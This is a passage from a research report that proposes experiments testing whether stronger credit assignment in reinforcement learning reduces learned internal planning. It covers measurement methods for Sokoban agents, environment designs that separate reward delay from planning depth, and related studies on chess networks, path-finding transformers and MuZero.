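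The researchers made eight such levels and gave each corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. They then reflected and rotated the levels and tested the agent with zero to five thinking steps. The table gives the number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels at each corridor length. The last column adds the three ticks that the agent always runs before a move.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
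|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

The paper's text gives the second length as 4 when it reports these results, but this is almost certainly an error, since the set has no corridors of that length. The number of levels is also unclear, because the paper gives 80 for each length, but eight levels in eight orientations make 64.

Every four extra squares required one more thinking step. Each step lasts three ticks, and the agent can move only after completing a step, so 14 squares may have needed anywhere from 10 to 12 ticks, and 2 squares from 1 to 3. The 12 extra squares therefore took between 7 and 11 ticks, or about 1.1 to 1.7 squares per tick. An experimenter could compare this rate between agents with weak and strong credit assignment.

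The increase with length matters more than the success rate at any one length. An agent that had learned never to push a box into a corridor entrance would solve these levels without thinking steps, however long the corridor was. But a very fast planner would also show no increase. An experimenter could distinguish the two by adding decoy levels in which the corridor is empty and the box belongs on the entrance target. An agent following the learned rule would still push the box aside, while a planner should push it onto the target. The measure should be the first push, because an agent that chooses wrongly in a decoy level might still recover and solve it.

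An increase with length could also have a cause other than planning. Convolutions pass information from square to square, so a signal from the far end takes longer to travel through a longer corridor. That signal could be a simple warning that a box remains to be moved, without any representation of a route. The decoded plans make this less likely for the main agent. In Bush and colleagues' examples with 14-square corridors, the agent initially plans to push the first box onto the entrance target. During the thinking steps, a path grows back from the far end, and the plan for that box changes when the path reaches the entrance.

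### Agents on which the measures disagree

Bush and colleagues applied their methods to three other Sokoban agents. DRC(1,9) has one layer and runs nine ticks per step, while DRC(9,1) has nine layers and runs one tick. Both therefore make nine layer updates per step, as DRC(3,3) does. The third agent is a *ResNet*, a network that passes the board once through a stack of 24 blocks and has no memory between steps.

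| | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100 million | 100 million | 250 million |
| New levels solved | 84.9% | 94.2% | Not reported |
| Extra medium levels with five thinking steps | 0.8% | 5.3% | None possible |
| Where probes find box routes | Its only layer | Layers 6 to 8 | Best around layer 10 |
| Where probes find the agent's route | Its only layer | Layers 8 and 9 | Best around layer 16 |

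DRC(9,1) plans far more than DRC(1,9) when planning is measured by the gain from thinking steps. DRC(1,9) solved only eight more levels with thinking steps, if the test used 1,000 medium levels as it did for the main agent. But plans can be decoded from both networks with probes, and interventions change the routes of both agents. Two measures from the same pause can also disagree. DRC(1,9)'s decoded plans became more accurate over the 45 ticks of its five thinking steps, but it solved hardly any more levels.

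One possible reason is that much of the improvement came in the first nine ticks, which the agent runs before every move anyway. Another is that a single layer is too small to work out the harder levels, however long it runs. The results do not show which explanation is right, but they do show that a network can form and use plans and still have a low B.

Probe scores can also underestimate how much an agent plans. Averaging them over all layers would do this for DRC(9,1), because its first five layers hold little of the plan. The layer where probes are most accurate is not always the one that most affects behaviour. Probes for box routes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but interventions on box routes worked much better at layer 6.

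Measures based on thinking steps do not work for the ResNet. The network has no memory, so holding the agent still makes it repeat the same calculation on the same board. B and any improvement from one step to the next are therefore always zero. Yet Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in this network. Its probe scores rose over the early layers, interventions in the first layer were very successful, and some decoded plans changed from an unworkable route to a better one. In two of the four examples they show, the network had a successful plan by layer 10.

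An experimenter could instead measure the ResNet's improvement from layer to layer, but this is not the same as improvement over ticks. Each layer has its own weights and may store information differently, so a linear probe can miss a plan that is still there. The ResNet's probe scores fall in the later layers, possibly because the network is turning its plan into a single action. The corridor test must also change, because without thinking steps it can record only the longest corridor the agent handles.

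These differences are a good reason to compare credit-assignment treatments within one architecture. If an experimenter repeats the comparison with another network, the change in score within each network is informative, but the two networks' raw scores are not comparable.

### Changing and erasing the plan

The experimenter can measure an intervention's effect by subtracting the success rate with random vectors from the success rate with the probe's vectors. For box routes in DRC(3,3), the difference is about 25 percentage points in the first layer and 77 in the third, so the result depends heavily on the layer.

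Bush and colleagues multiplied the vectors by different amounts and found that very weak and very strong interventions failed more often. Very weak interventions hardly change the plan, and very strong ones push the activations outside their normal range. DRC(9,1) and the ResNet needed vectors four times as strong as those in the main experiment. If strong credit assignment changed the typical size of the activations, a fixed intervention strength could produce a difference between the groups unrelated to planning. The experimenter should therefore choose the layer and strength for each agent using one set of levels and measure success on another.

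A higher success rate for an intervention does not mean that the agent plans more. Taufeeque and colleagues' best result for forcing a different next move, 99.7%, came from channels that hold only the immediate next action. The same intervention would probably work on an agent that never looks ahead. Levels with a long and a short route are a better test, because the network has to complete the long route from one changed square. But a network that checked its plans carefully might reject the detour and return to the short route, which would lower the success rate. Interventions are therefore more useful for confirming that an agent uses a plan than for measuring how much it plans.

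Erasing the plan gives a more useful number. Taufeeque and colleagues did this by clearing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. Because their path channels outnumber the others, the fairest comparison uses equal numbers:

$$E = \text{loss}(\text{37 path channels}) - \text{loss}(\text{37 other channels})$$

Their figures give E = 41.3 − 10.5, or about 31 percentage points. This measure is the most directly related to the substitution prediction, because if direct responses have replaced planning, erasing the stored plan should barely reduce the agent's performance.

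The main weakness of E is that it can miss planning when an agent rebuilds its plan at every step. DRC(3,3) makes nine layer updates before each move, which may be enough to find a short route from scratch, so clearing its memory between steps might do little harm. Clearing the path channels at every tick would prevent most rebuilding but disturb the network more. Comparing the two versions would show how much the agent relies on plans from earlier steps and how much it rebuilds.

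The choice of levels can also inflate E. Taufeeque and colleagues used medium levels, which were selected in a way that makes success especially likely to depend on stored calculations. Including ordinary levels would give a fairer estimate of how much the agent relies on its plan in its training environment.

Finally, the experimenter has to find the path channels in every trained agent, which would be slow to do by hand for dozens of agents. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled channels automatically in their four additional networks, based on how well each channel's values predicted later movements. This method would make E practical for a larger experiment, but it again depends on the agent's behaviour. The experimenter should check that a difference in E between groups does not simply reflect how many channels the method found in each.

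### A recommended set

For DRC agents in Sokoban, the most informative combination is probably the following:

1. Use interventions on long and short routes as an entry test for the probes. If the probe's vectors do no better than random ones in any layer, the probe has not found a plan that the agent uses, and the experimenter needs a different target.
2. Make E the main measure, with equal numbers of path channels and other channels. Measure it on ordinary and medium levels, and clear the channels once per step in one version and at every tick in the other.
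3. Simulate the decoded box routes and record the share that would work. Report S as well, with an untrained network as the baseline and new probes for each agent.
4. Run the corridor test with decoy levels. It needs no probes, so it can reveal planning that the chosen probes miss.
5. Report B and the improvement over ticks as supporting evidence, since both can fall when planning becomes faster.

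If strong credit assignment replaced planning with direct responses, E and the share of decoded routes that work should fall. The agents should also need no more thinking steps for long corridors than for short ones, and they should make mistakes on the decoys. If strong credit assignment instead made planning faster, the agents would need fewer thinking steps, but their decoded routes would still work and they would handle the decoys correctly. An average of all the measures could hide this difference, so the experimenter should choose the main measure before training and report the others separately.

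## Environments that separate reward delay from planning depth

Testing the conjecture requires an environment where the experimenter can delay the reward without making the agent look further ahead. Most standard tasks don't allow this.

### Why the usual tasks fall short

In Gridworld, one of the navigation tasks that Guez and colleagues used, reward delay and route length increase together. Each episode places the agent, a goal and between 12 and 24 square obstacles at random on a 32-by-32 grid. The agent earns 1 point at the goal, loses 1 if it steps on an obstacle, and loses 0.01 at every other step. Moving the goal from 10 moves away to 40 delays the reward by 30 steps and makes the route 30 moves longer. If agents trained on distant goals planned more, the cause could be either the later reward or the longer route.

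Tasks from research on credit assignment have the opposite problem. In Key-to-Door, experimenters can make the delay as long as they like, but taking the key is always right, so the agent doesn't need to plan. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* describes a variant with two keys. The agent loses 1 point if it opens the door with the yellow key, 2 if it uses the red key, and 5 if it doesn't open the door. The best choice depends on something that happens much later, but the yellow key is best in every episode, so a fixed preference for it is enough.

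A formal definition helps to separate delay from depth. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define the *credit assignment length* of a situation as the number of steps before the best action starts to pay off:

$$c(h) = \min\{\,n : G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a') \text{ for every worse action } a'\,\}$$

Here h is what the agent has observed so far, a* is a best action, and G<sub>n</sub> is the expected reward over the next n steps. The credit assignment length of a task is the longest such delay an optimal agent encounters. This length is 40 for a Gridworld goal 40 moves away.

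Credit assignment length can increase without increasing planning depth. Suppose the agent reaches the goal after 40 moves, then has to wait 100 steps for its point, and nothing it does during the wait affects the reward. The credit assignment length rises to 140, but the agent still has only 40 moves to plan.

### Sokoban's rewards

Sokoban is a natural starting point because some agents trained on it are known to plan, but those agents did not learn from sparse reward. The agent earns 10 points for completing a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target. In a level with four boxes, a solution that never pushes a box off a target earns 14 points minus the step costs, and the agent receives three of those points before the final push.

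Suppose a level takes 36 steps, about the trained agent's average, and a box reaches a target every nine steps. With γ = 0.97, the four box rewards are together worth about 2.1 points at the start of the level, and the completion bonus is worth about 3.3. The bonus is still the largest part of the return, so late reward matters in Sokoban. But the agent gets its first feedback after nine steps, well within a 20-step unroll.

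Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in every Sokoban agent they trained on these rewards, so planning can develop when part of the reward arrives early. This result counts against the claim that agents plan only when all the reward arrives late, but it doesn't show whether a longer delay would make them plan more.

The box rewards can also mislead the agent. In the corridor levels, taking the immediate point at the entrance forfeits the completion bonus, so an agent that gets too little credit for the bonus will probably take the point. The agent's choice therefore shows whether training has taught it to value the late reward.

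An experimenter could remove the box rewards and keep only the reward for completion. The reward would then be sparse, but its delay would depend on the length of the solution, as in Gridworld. Exploration would also become harder, since an untrained agent rarely gets four boxes onto four targets by chance.

### Crossing delay with layouts

A better design varies the reward delay and the need for planning independently. The delay is either short or long. The layouts either come from a fixed set, for which the agent can store responses, or are new in almost every episode. Each of the four combinations has one group of agents with weak credit assignment and one with strong, which makes eight groups. The table gives the expected Δ, the change in planning when credit assignment improves.

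| | Fixed set of layouts | New layout in almost every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Short delay | About zero | About zero |
| Long delay | Negative under substitution | About zero under independence, positive under complementarity |

The fixed set should fall in the middle range, where only agents with strong credit assignment can store the answers. Δ could also be negative for new layouts if agents with strong credit assignment learn a general shortcut.

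The short-delay groups act as a control. When the reward comes immediately, strong credit assignment has little to improve, so a large Δ would suggest that the treatment affects planning in some other way, such as by changing how much the agent explores. The experimenter can remove such side effects by subtracting:

$$I = \Delta_{\text{long}} - \Delta_{\text{short}}$$

Suppose strong credit assignment reduces the planning measure by 15 points when the delay is long and by 6 when it is short. Then I = −9, and only those 9 points count as evidence for substitution. The subtraction works only if the side effects are about equally large at both delays.

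Guez and colleagues used restricted training sets, which is a precedent for varying the layouts. Their set of 1,000 levels made learning harder, so 10,000 is a more sensible starting point, though a pilot study would have to confirm that it suits both strengths of credit assignment.

### Adding a wait

The experimenter can lengthen the reward delay by adding a 100-step waiting period between levels, during which the agent's actions have no effect. The completion bonus arrives at the start of the wait in the short-delay condition and at the end in the long-delay condition. Both conditions use the same puzzles, so they require the same planning depth.

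Both conditions need the wait, because if only the long-delay agents had to wait, they would see far fewer levels in the same number of training steps. After a 36-step level, 100 waiting steps make up almost three quarters of the episode. Levels that the agent fails should also end with a wait, because otherwise the agent could tell from the wait that it had succeeded. The wait comes after the last move, so the agent can't use it as thinking time, provided the network's memory resets before the next level.

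At 136 steps per episode, 250 million training steps is about 1.8 million episodes. An agent would see each level about 184 times if trained on 10,000 levels, and about twice if trained on 900,000. The existing Sokoban levels could therefore supply both the fixed set and a close approximation to new layouts.

Setting γ to 1 during the wait keeps the bonus at its full value in both conditions, so the best policy is the same. If γ stayed at 0.97, a 100-step wait would shrink the bonus to about half a point, less than the reward for one box, and the long-delay agents would have an incentive to collect the nearest point instead of finishing the level. The delay still makes credit assignment harder when γ is 1, because the reward arrives several unrolls after the final push.

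A task called Chain, also from *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, does the reverse. The agent moves along a row of 17 states for ten steps and then earns a point if it visited one particular state. The researchers set γ to zero for the step that leads to the reward, which simulates an infinite delay because value estimates can't carry credit across that step. The standard agent never learned the task. Such an extreme delay would be useless here, because the weak-credit agents have to learn the puzzle before their planning can be compared with other agents' planning. Delaying the completion bonus but not the box rewards makes total failure less likely.

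### What the agent sees during the wait

Delaying the reward might not make credit assignment much harder if the screen still shows the final board during the wait. The network then only has to learn that a board with every box on a target is worth ten points. This is true in every level, so each solved level helps the network learn it. After that, the value estimate rises as soon as the agent completes a level, which works almost like an immediate reward.

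Random rewards during the wait, like the apples in Key-to-Door, would not help much. If they added noise with a standard deviation of 50 points, the same calculation as for the four corridors shows that the network would need about 800 solved and 800 unsolved levels to detect the ten-point difference reliably. That is less than 0.1% of the 1.8 million episodes.

Showing a blank screen during the delay before the reward would make credit assignment harder, but it would also test memory. Nothing on the screen would show whether the agent had solved the level, so the network could predict the reward only if it remembered the outcome.

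Ni and colleagues make this problem precise by defining several kinds of memory length. The *policy memory length* is how far back the agent's choice of action depends on its observations. The *reward memory length* is how far back the history needed to predict the current reward extends. When every reward arrives n steps late in an otherwise fully observable environment, the best policy needs a memory of at most one step, but predicting the reward needs a memory of n steps. The agent therefore needs the longer memory to estimate value, not to choose actions.

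Tasks with the same credit assignment length can require different amounts of memory. In Umbrella Length, the agent makes one important choice at the start, and the result stays visible until the reward arrives at the end. The credit assignment length is the whole episode, but the memory length is only one step. In delayed Catch, the credit assignment length and the reward memory length are both the whole episode, because the final reward depends on catches that are no longer visible. Key-to-Door has the same two lengths, so a failure there could come from poor memory as well as poor credit assignment.

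Two maze tasks help separate memory from long-term credit assignment. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the start which of two arms contains the goal, then walks down a long corridor and turns. Any wrong move in the corridor is penalized immediately, so the task tests memory but not long-term credit assignment. In the Active T-Maze, the agent must first step away from the corridor to see where the goal is, and this step is rewarded only at the final turn. Ni and colleagues compared agents with LSTM and Transformer memory. The Transformer agents, which can look back directly at earlier observations, solved the passive maze even when they had to remember 1,500 steps, but failed the active maze at 250. They could remember long enough and did reach the junction, so the obstacle was probably credit assignment.

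The LSTM agents began to fail even the passive maze at 250 steps. DRC agents also use a form of LSTM, and their usual training passes gradients through memory for only 20 steps. If they failed to learn from a bonus that came after a long blank screen, poor memory could be the reason. Training the network to remember outcomes might also change how it plans.

The cleanest solution is probably to keep the wait out of the agent's network. The agent's network stops when the level ends, and a separate value network with its own memory processes the blank screens. The learner uses that network's first estimate as the value of finishing the level. Remembering the outcome is then the separate network's job, and the experimenter can check how much credit crosses the wait:

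$$\kappa = \frac{V(\text{after a solved level}) - V(\text{after a failed level})}{10}$$

Both estimates come from the first waiting step. The final push receives the full bonus if κ is 1 and none of it if κ is 0. A pilot study with waits of 20, 50 and 100 steps could find a length at which κ stays well below 1 for much of training but the agents still learn. A visible board would probably bring κ close to 1 early on, and the long-delay condition would then differ little from the short one.

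### Choosing an environment

The table compares six candidates. An exact solution means that a program can calculate the best moves, which the solver treatment requires.

| Environment | Control over delay | Need for planning | Exact solutions | Probes for plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban with completion-only reward | Good with an added wait | High | Practical for small levels | Available, with successful interventions |
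| Boxworld | Good with a wait or longer walks | High | Easy | Need new targets |
| Key-to-Door | Very good | Very low | Easy | Little to look for |
| Delayed Catch | Good, through the number of balls | Very low | Easy | Little to look for |
| Mini PacMan | Poor | Moderate | Impractical | Preliminary, without interventions |
| Generated key-and-door mazes | Good with an added wait | Adjustable | Easy | Need adapting from Sokoban |

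Key-to-Door and delayed Catch are unsuitable for the main comparison because they require so little planning. In Catch, each ball falls straight down a seven-by-seven screen, so the agent never has to look more than a few steps ahead. Delayed Catch would still make a good control, because if the planning measure rose there when the delay increased, it would probably be responding to something other than planning. Adding balls lengthens the delay, but it also makes each catch a smaller part of the final reward.

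Boxworld separates delay from depth more naturally. The agent collects coloured keys that open boxes of the same colour, and most boxes contain another key. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can lead to a dead end. In the version Guez and colleagues used, the correct sequence has at most four boxes. Placing the boxes further apart delays the reward without making the sequence longer, though the agent then has further to walk.

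Their DRC agent learned to solve about 80% of Boxworld levels in 200 million steps, compared with about 50% for the best ResNet. Training-set size affected its performance much as it did in Sokoban. But they tested the benefit of extra thinking time only in Sokoban, so the evidence for planning in Boxworld is weaker. Probes would need new targets, such as which boxes the agent will open and in what order.

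Such targets can be difficult to find. In Mini PacMan, the concept that had worked in Sokoban failed, and Bush and colleagues found the 16-step version only after some experimentation. They trained a DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps, with a new 13-by-13 maze in each episode. The agent earned 1 point for food, 2 for a power pill and 5 for eating a ghost, which it could do only for 20 steps after taking a pill.

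Even this result was ambiguous. Probes that read a single square could predict fairly well whether the agent would visit it within 16 steps, but probes that also predicted the direction did much better when they read a three-by-three patch. The network may therefore represent only which squares the agent will visit, or it may spread the directions over neighbouring squares. The agent sometimes changed large parts of the decoded routes, which looks like planning, but without interventions it is unclear whether it uses these routes to choose its moves.

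Searching for a working target is also a risk for the credit-assignment experiment, because a difference between groups could come from the choice of time window if the researchers tried many and kept the one that worked best. Mini PacMan's other disadvantages are that food is on almost every square at first, so most of the reward is immediate, and that the moving ghosts make exact solutions impractical.

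Generated key-and-door mazes would avoid most of these problems. Each maze would contain two keys, two matching doors and one treasure, and the agent could take only one key. The walls would determine which door leads to the treasure, so the agent would have to work out the route before choosing a key. The experimenter could increase the planning depth by making the route longer, and the reward delay by adding waiting time. A 13-by-13 grid has at most 845 possible situations (169 positions, each with no key, either key, or either key and its door open), so a program could solve each maze almost instantly.

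The Sokoban probe for the agent's own route might carry over to these mazes, since Sokoban and the mazes are both grids with local movement. But it did not carry over to Mini PacMan, so the experimenter would first have to test it with interventions on pilot agents.

Sokoban is therefore the best environment for the first comparison. Removing the box rewards would give the purest test of delay, but it is safer to start by keeping them and delaying only the completion bonus, so that agents with weak credit assignment can still learn. If strong credit assignment changes planning in Sokoban, the key-and-door mazes would be the best place to check whether the effect holds elsewhere.

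## What the closest existing studies show

Nobody appears to have tested this yet. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026, one for papers since January 2025 and one for papers since June 2025, found no study that varies credit assignment and measures internal planning. They could have missed one, because they did not cover forums, news or the rest of the web, and neither looked specifically for work on sparse rewards or discounting.

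One reason for the gap is that researchers on the two topics measure different things. The papers that introduced RUDDER, synthetic returns and COCOA compare training methods by returns, learning speed and the accuracy of the credit, but they don't report how the trained network chooses its actions. Studies of planning look inside the network but train it with one method, and Bush and colleagues left the role of training factors to future work. The 11 findings that Du and Chung asked AI systems to rediscover also concern what a trained agent represents and does, rather than which aspects of its training made it plan.

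*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) is the closest theoretical work to this question. In its formal model, an agent can change its internal state before it acts, and "thinking" emerges when these changes lead to better actions. The model explains why reward alone can favour thinking, but it doesn't show whether better credit assignment would reduce it. The remaining evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from chess.

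### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search explores possible lines of play, mostly the promising ones. The researchers switched it off, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through the network's 15 layers. Even without search, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

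They began with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They removed those that a weaker version of the network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for them, and those that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move, two moves earlier.

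The network is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time. They made a small change to the board that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the main network on both boards and copied one square's activations from the run on the changed board into the run on the original, a technique called *activation patching*. If the network's answer gets much worse, that square's activations held information the answer depended on.

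In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. An *attention head* moves information between positions in a transformer. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the strength of that one connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a far larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with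 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

These experiments are strong evidence that the network uses future moves in difficult positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary play, because the researchers selected puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead. The researchers also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which internal search requires.

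*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined how far ahead the network looks and whether it considers alternative lines. Probes detected information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, though their accuracy there was low. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as in a sacrifice, and much less in other puzzles. On a set of 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one plan, although it does not show the kind of step-by-step revision seen in the Sokoban agents. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Leela's network reasons about moves in parallel, and relates this to the design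 of the part that outputs its moves.

### A teacher that searches

Leela's network did not learn its moves from late rewards. As Jenner and colleagues explain in an appendix, it learned by supervision from searches that an earlier network had guided. For each position s, the search records N(s,a), the number of times it visited move a. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

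For example, if the search made 700 of its 800 visits to one move, the network learns to give that move a probability of 0.875. Every position has its own target, so training doesn't require determining which move deserves credit for a win 60 moves later. The network also learns to predict the game's result, which is known only at the end, using most of the same layers it uses to choose moves. But the result does not directly determine which moves training makes more probable.

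Leela's policy therefore developed look-ahead even though it had nearly ideal credit assignment. This counts against the claim that networks learn to plan only when credit assignment is weak. It is much weaker evidence against substitution, which predicts a difference between networks trained with strong and weak credit, because there is no Leela trained with weak credit for comparison. Chess, like the generated layouts, also has too many positions for a network to store the answers, so strong credit need not eliminate planning even if substitution is true. The result fits independence at least as well as it fits substitution.

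Another complication is that the training targets came from a planner. The network saw only the search's visit counts, not the lines of play behind them, so it could not copy the search step by step. But the search had produced those counts by looking ahead, and doing some look-ahead itself is a good way for the network to predict them. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) similarly describes a newer Leela network as only imitating recorded search statistics. An agent that learns from reward alone has no search results to imitate. A useful comparison would be to train the same architecture from game results, without search, and repeat the patching experiments.

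### Plans that lose to habits

Even a network that looks ahead may not use the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but chose a different one in its final output. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves.

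The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and patching showed a similar pattern. The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the plan. When they changed the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

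When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so a poor training target does not explain the failure. The puzzles probably never occurred in training, so the network seems to have followed a pattern that works in most games but fails in these positions.

Strong credit could similarly strengthen direct responses in the proposed experiment until they override a plan that the network still forms. Probe scores would then stay high even though the agent no longer relied on planning, which is another reason to prefer the erasure measure E as the main outcome.

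### Finding paths without a reward

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem of a searching teacher in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a small six-layer transformer to find paths in 16-node trees, which are branching diagrams with a single root. The model received a shuffled list of the tree's connections, the root and a goal at the end of one branch, and had to write out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

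To choose the next node on the path, the model works backwards:

1. The first layer stores each node together with its parent and copies the goal to the position where the model will write its answer.
2. Each later layer looks up the parent of the node it has reached, which moves the search one level closer to the root.
3. With six layers, the model can climb five levels this way. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces.
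4. If this still isn't enough, it favours a child of the current node that has children of its own, since the path can continue from there.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climbing procedure by replacing a layer's attention output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. If the layer only finds that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept almost all of its performance. Disrupting the stored pieces of path had little or no effect on these paths but a large effect on longer ones, as expected if the model needs the pieces only for longer paths.

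Here too, every output had its own correct answer, so there was no delayed reward. A tree has only one path from root to goal, so the training answers would have been the same whatever method produced them, and the model must have developed its procedure without copying a search. This makes it a clearer counterexample than Leela to the claim that search-like computation requires weak credit assignment.

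However, it is a less convincing example of planning. Every node has only one parent, so the model never has to compare two routes as it climbs. It also has no rewards to predict. The learned procedure resembles the backward half of the Sokoban agents' search, but it doesn't evaluate or revise candidate plans.

A later theoretical paper, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), shows that even a one-layer transformer can learn this kind of path-finding if it writes out its intermediate steps. It first writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. This suggests that a network has less need to compute intermediate steps internally if it can write them out, regardless of how good its credit assignment is. The proposed experiment should therefore give both groups the same number of ticks and the same opportunities to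 pause.

### Where built-in search helps

Researchers can switch a built-in planner on and off. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* with MuZero, which uses Monte Carlo tree search over a learned model of its environment. The search normally provides targets for training the policy, chooses the actions that generate training data, and chooses the agent's actions during testing. The researchers compared five versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated robots. The scores below are medians, scaled so that a random policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

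| Version | Search for targets | Search for training actions | Search at test time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Hamrick and colleagues had expected this, partly because search compares the outcomes of different actions, which allows finer-grained credit assignment. Using full search to compute the training targets added about 22 points to the One-Step score. Search at test time added only about 10 points to a policy that had already trained with search. Only two tasks benefited strongly from test-time search: Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

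This could mean that an agent with a good enough training signal hardly needs to plan when it acts, but the five versions leave out the comparison that would test this. If strong credit reduces the need for planning, search at test time should help the One-Step agent more than it helps the Learn+Data agent, but Hamrick and colleagues added it only to the Learn+Data agent. Even that comparison would be imperfect, since the One-Step agent's less accurate value estimates might make its search less useful.

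Another explanation for the small benefit is that MuZero's policy network may have learned to look ahead internally, since it learns from search results, much as Leela's does. An external search would then add little because the network was already planning. Testing whether the network was planning or had stopped needing to would require probes and interventions on it, as in the Sokoban studies.

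Other results from the same experiments support the view that credit assignment and planning complement each other. When the researchers replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which expands every action equally, performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimates were unreliable for actions the policy rarely took, and that breadth-first search relied on those estimates without the policy to steer it away from bad moves. A planner that stops before the end of a game depends on its estimates of the positions it reaches. If better credit assignment improves those estimates, it could make planning more useful.

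Planning also improved generalisation only modestly. The researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a version of Mini PacMan and tested them on new mazes. Search with the learned model helped very slightly and search with a perfect simulator helped somewhat more, but neither worked nearly as well as training on the new mazes directly. This slightly weakens the argument for independence, which relies on planners coping well with new layouts. However, the poor generalisation may come from the policy and value estimates that guided the search rather than from planning itself.

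### Planning as a way to assign credit

Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, studied planning as a method of credit assignment. Their agents used background planning, with models that looked either forward or backward in time. A forward model predicts what follows a state. A backward model predicts which states could have come before it, so that when the value of a state s changes, the agent can update a likely predecessor s̃:

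$$v(\tilde s) \leftarrow v(\tilde s) + \alpha\,\big[r(\tilde s, s) + \gamma\, v(s) - v(\tilde s)\big]$$

Here α is the learning rate and r(s̃, s) is the predicted reward between the two states.

Whether backward or forward planning worked better depended on the environment. Backward planning produced more accurate values when 500 states led into 50 and those into 5, because one discovery can correct the estimates for many earlier states. Forward planning did better in the opposite arrangement, with 5 states leading into 50 and those into 500, because an accurate estimate must account for many possible futures. In a small navigation task, backward planning also found good behaviour faster when rewards were noisy, unless the noise was extreme.

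For both kinds of planning, the best states to update depended on whether the agent also learned directly from each step. When it did, planning helped most if it updated states that direct learning had not just changed. Without direct learning, planning worked best when it updated the states that direct learning would have changed. This is a form of substitution between planning and direct learning, but it happens within training. Chelu and colleagues chose when the agent planned and measured how well it learned, whereas the conjecture treats planning as the outcome.

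### From built-in planners to learned ones

Results about built-in planners can show where planning is useful, and therefore where training might produce it. They apply only partly to model-free networks, which have to learn a search procedure, while MuZero has a working one from the start of training. Credit assignment could therefore affect whether a model-free network develops a planner at all.

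A learned planner is also harder to separate from the rest of the agent. Hamrick and colleagues could remove the search and leave the policy intact, but in a DRC agent the same layers produce the plan, the direct responses and the value estimate, so a change in credit assignment affects all three.

The benefit of adding search to a finished agent is a poor guide to what the agent learned to do internally. For example, Sokoban was not among the tasks where MuZero benefited strongly from search at test time, yet it is where researchers have the best evidence of learned planning in model-free agents.

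The table sets out what each line of work would need to add to become a test of the conjecture.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER, synthetic returns and COCOA papers | Method of credit assignment | Returns, learning speed, accuracy of credit | A measure of internal planning |
| Bush and colleagues | Architecture and game | Decoded plans, effects of interventions, gains from thinking time | Agents with different credit assignment |
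| Jenner and colleagues | Nothing in training | Look-ahead along the best line of play | A network trained from reward, without a searching teacher |
| Cruz | Nothing in training | Look-ahead to the seventh move, alternative lines | The same |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Nothing in training | Whether the final move follows the look-ahead | Evidence on how training affects the balance between plans and habits |
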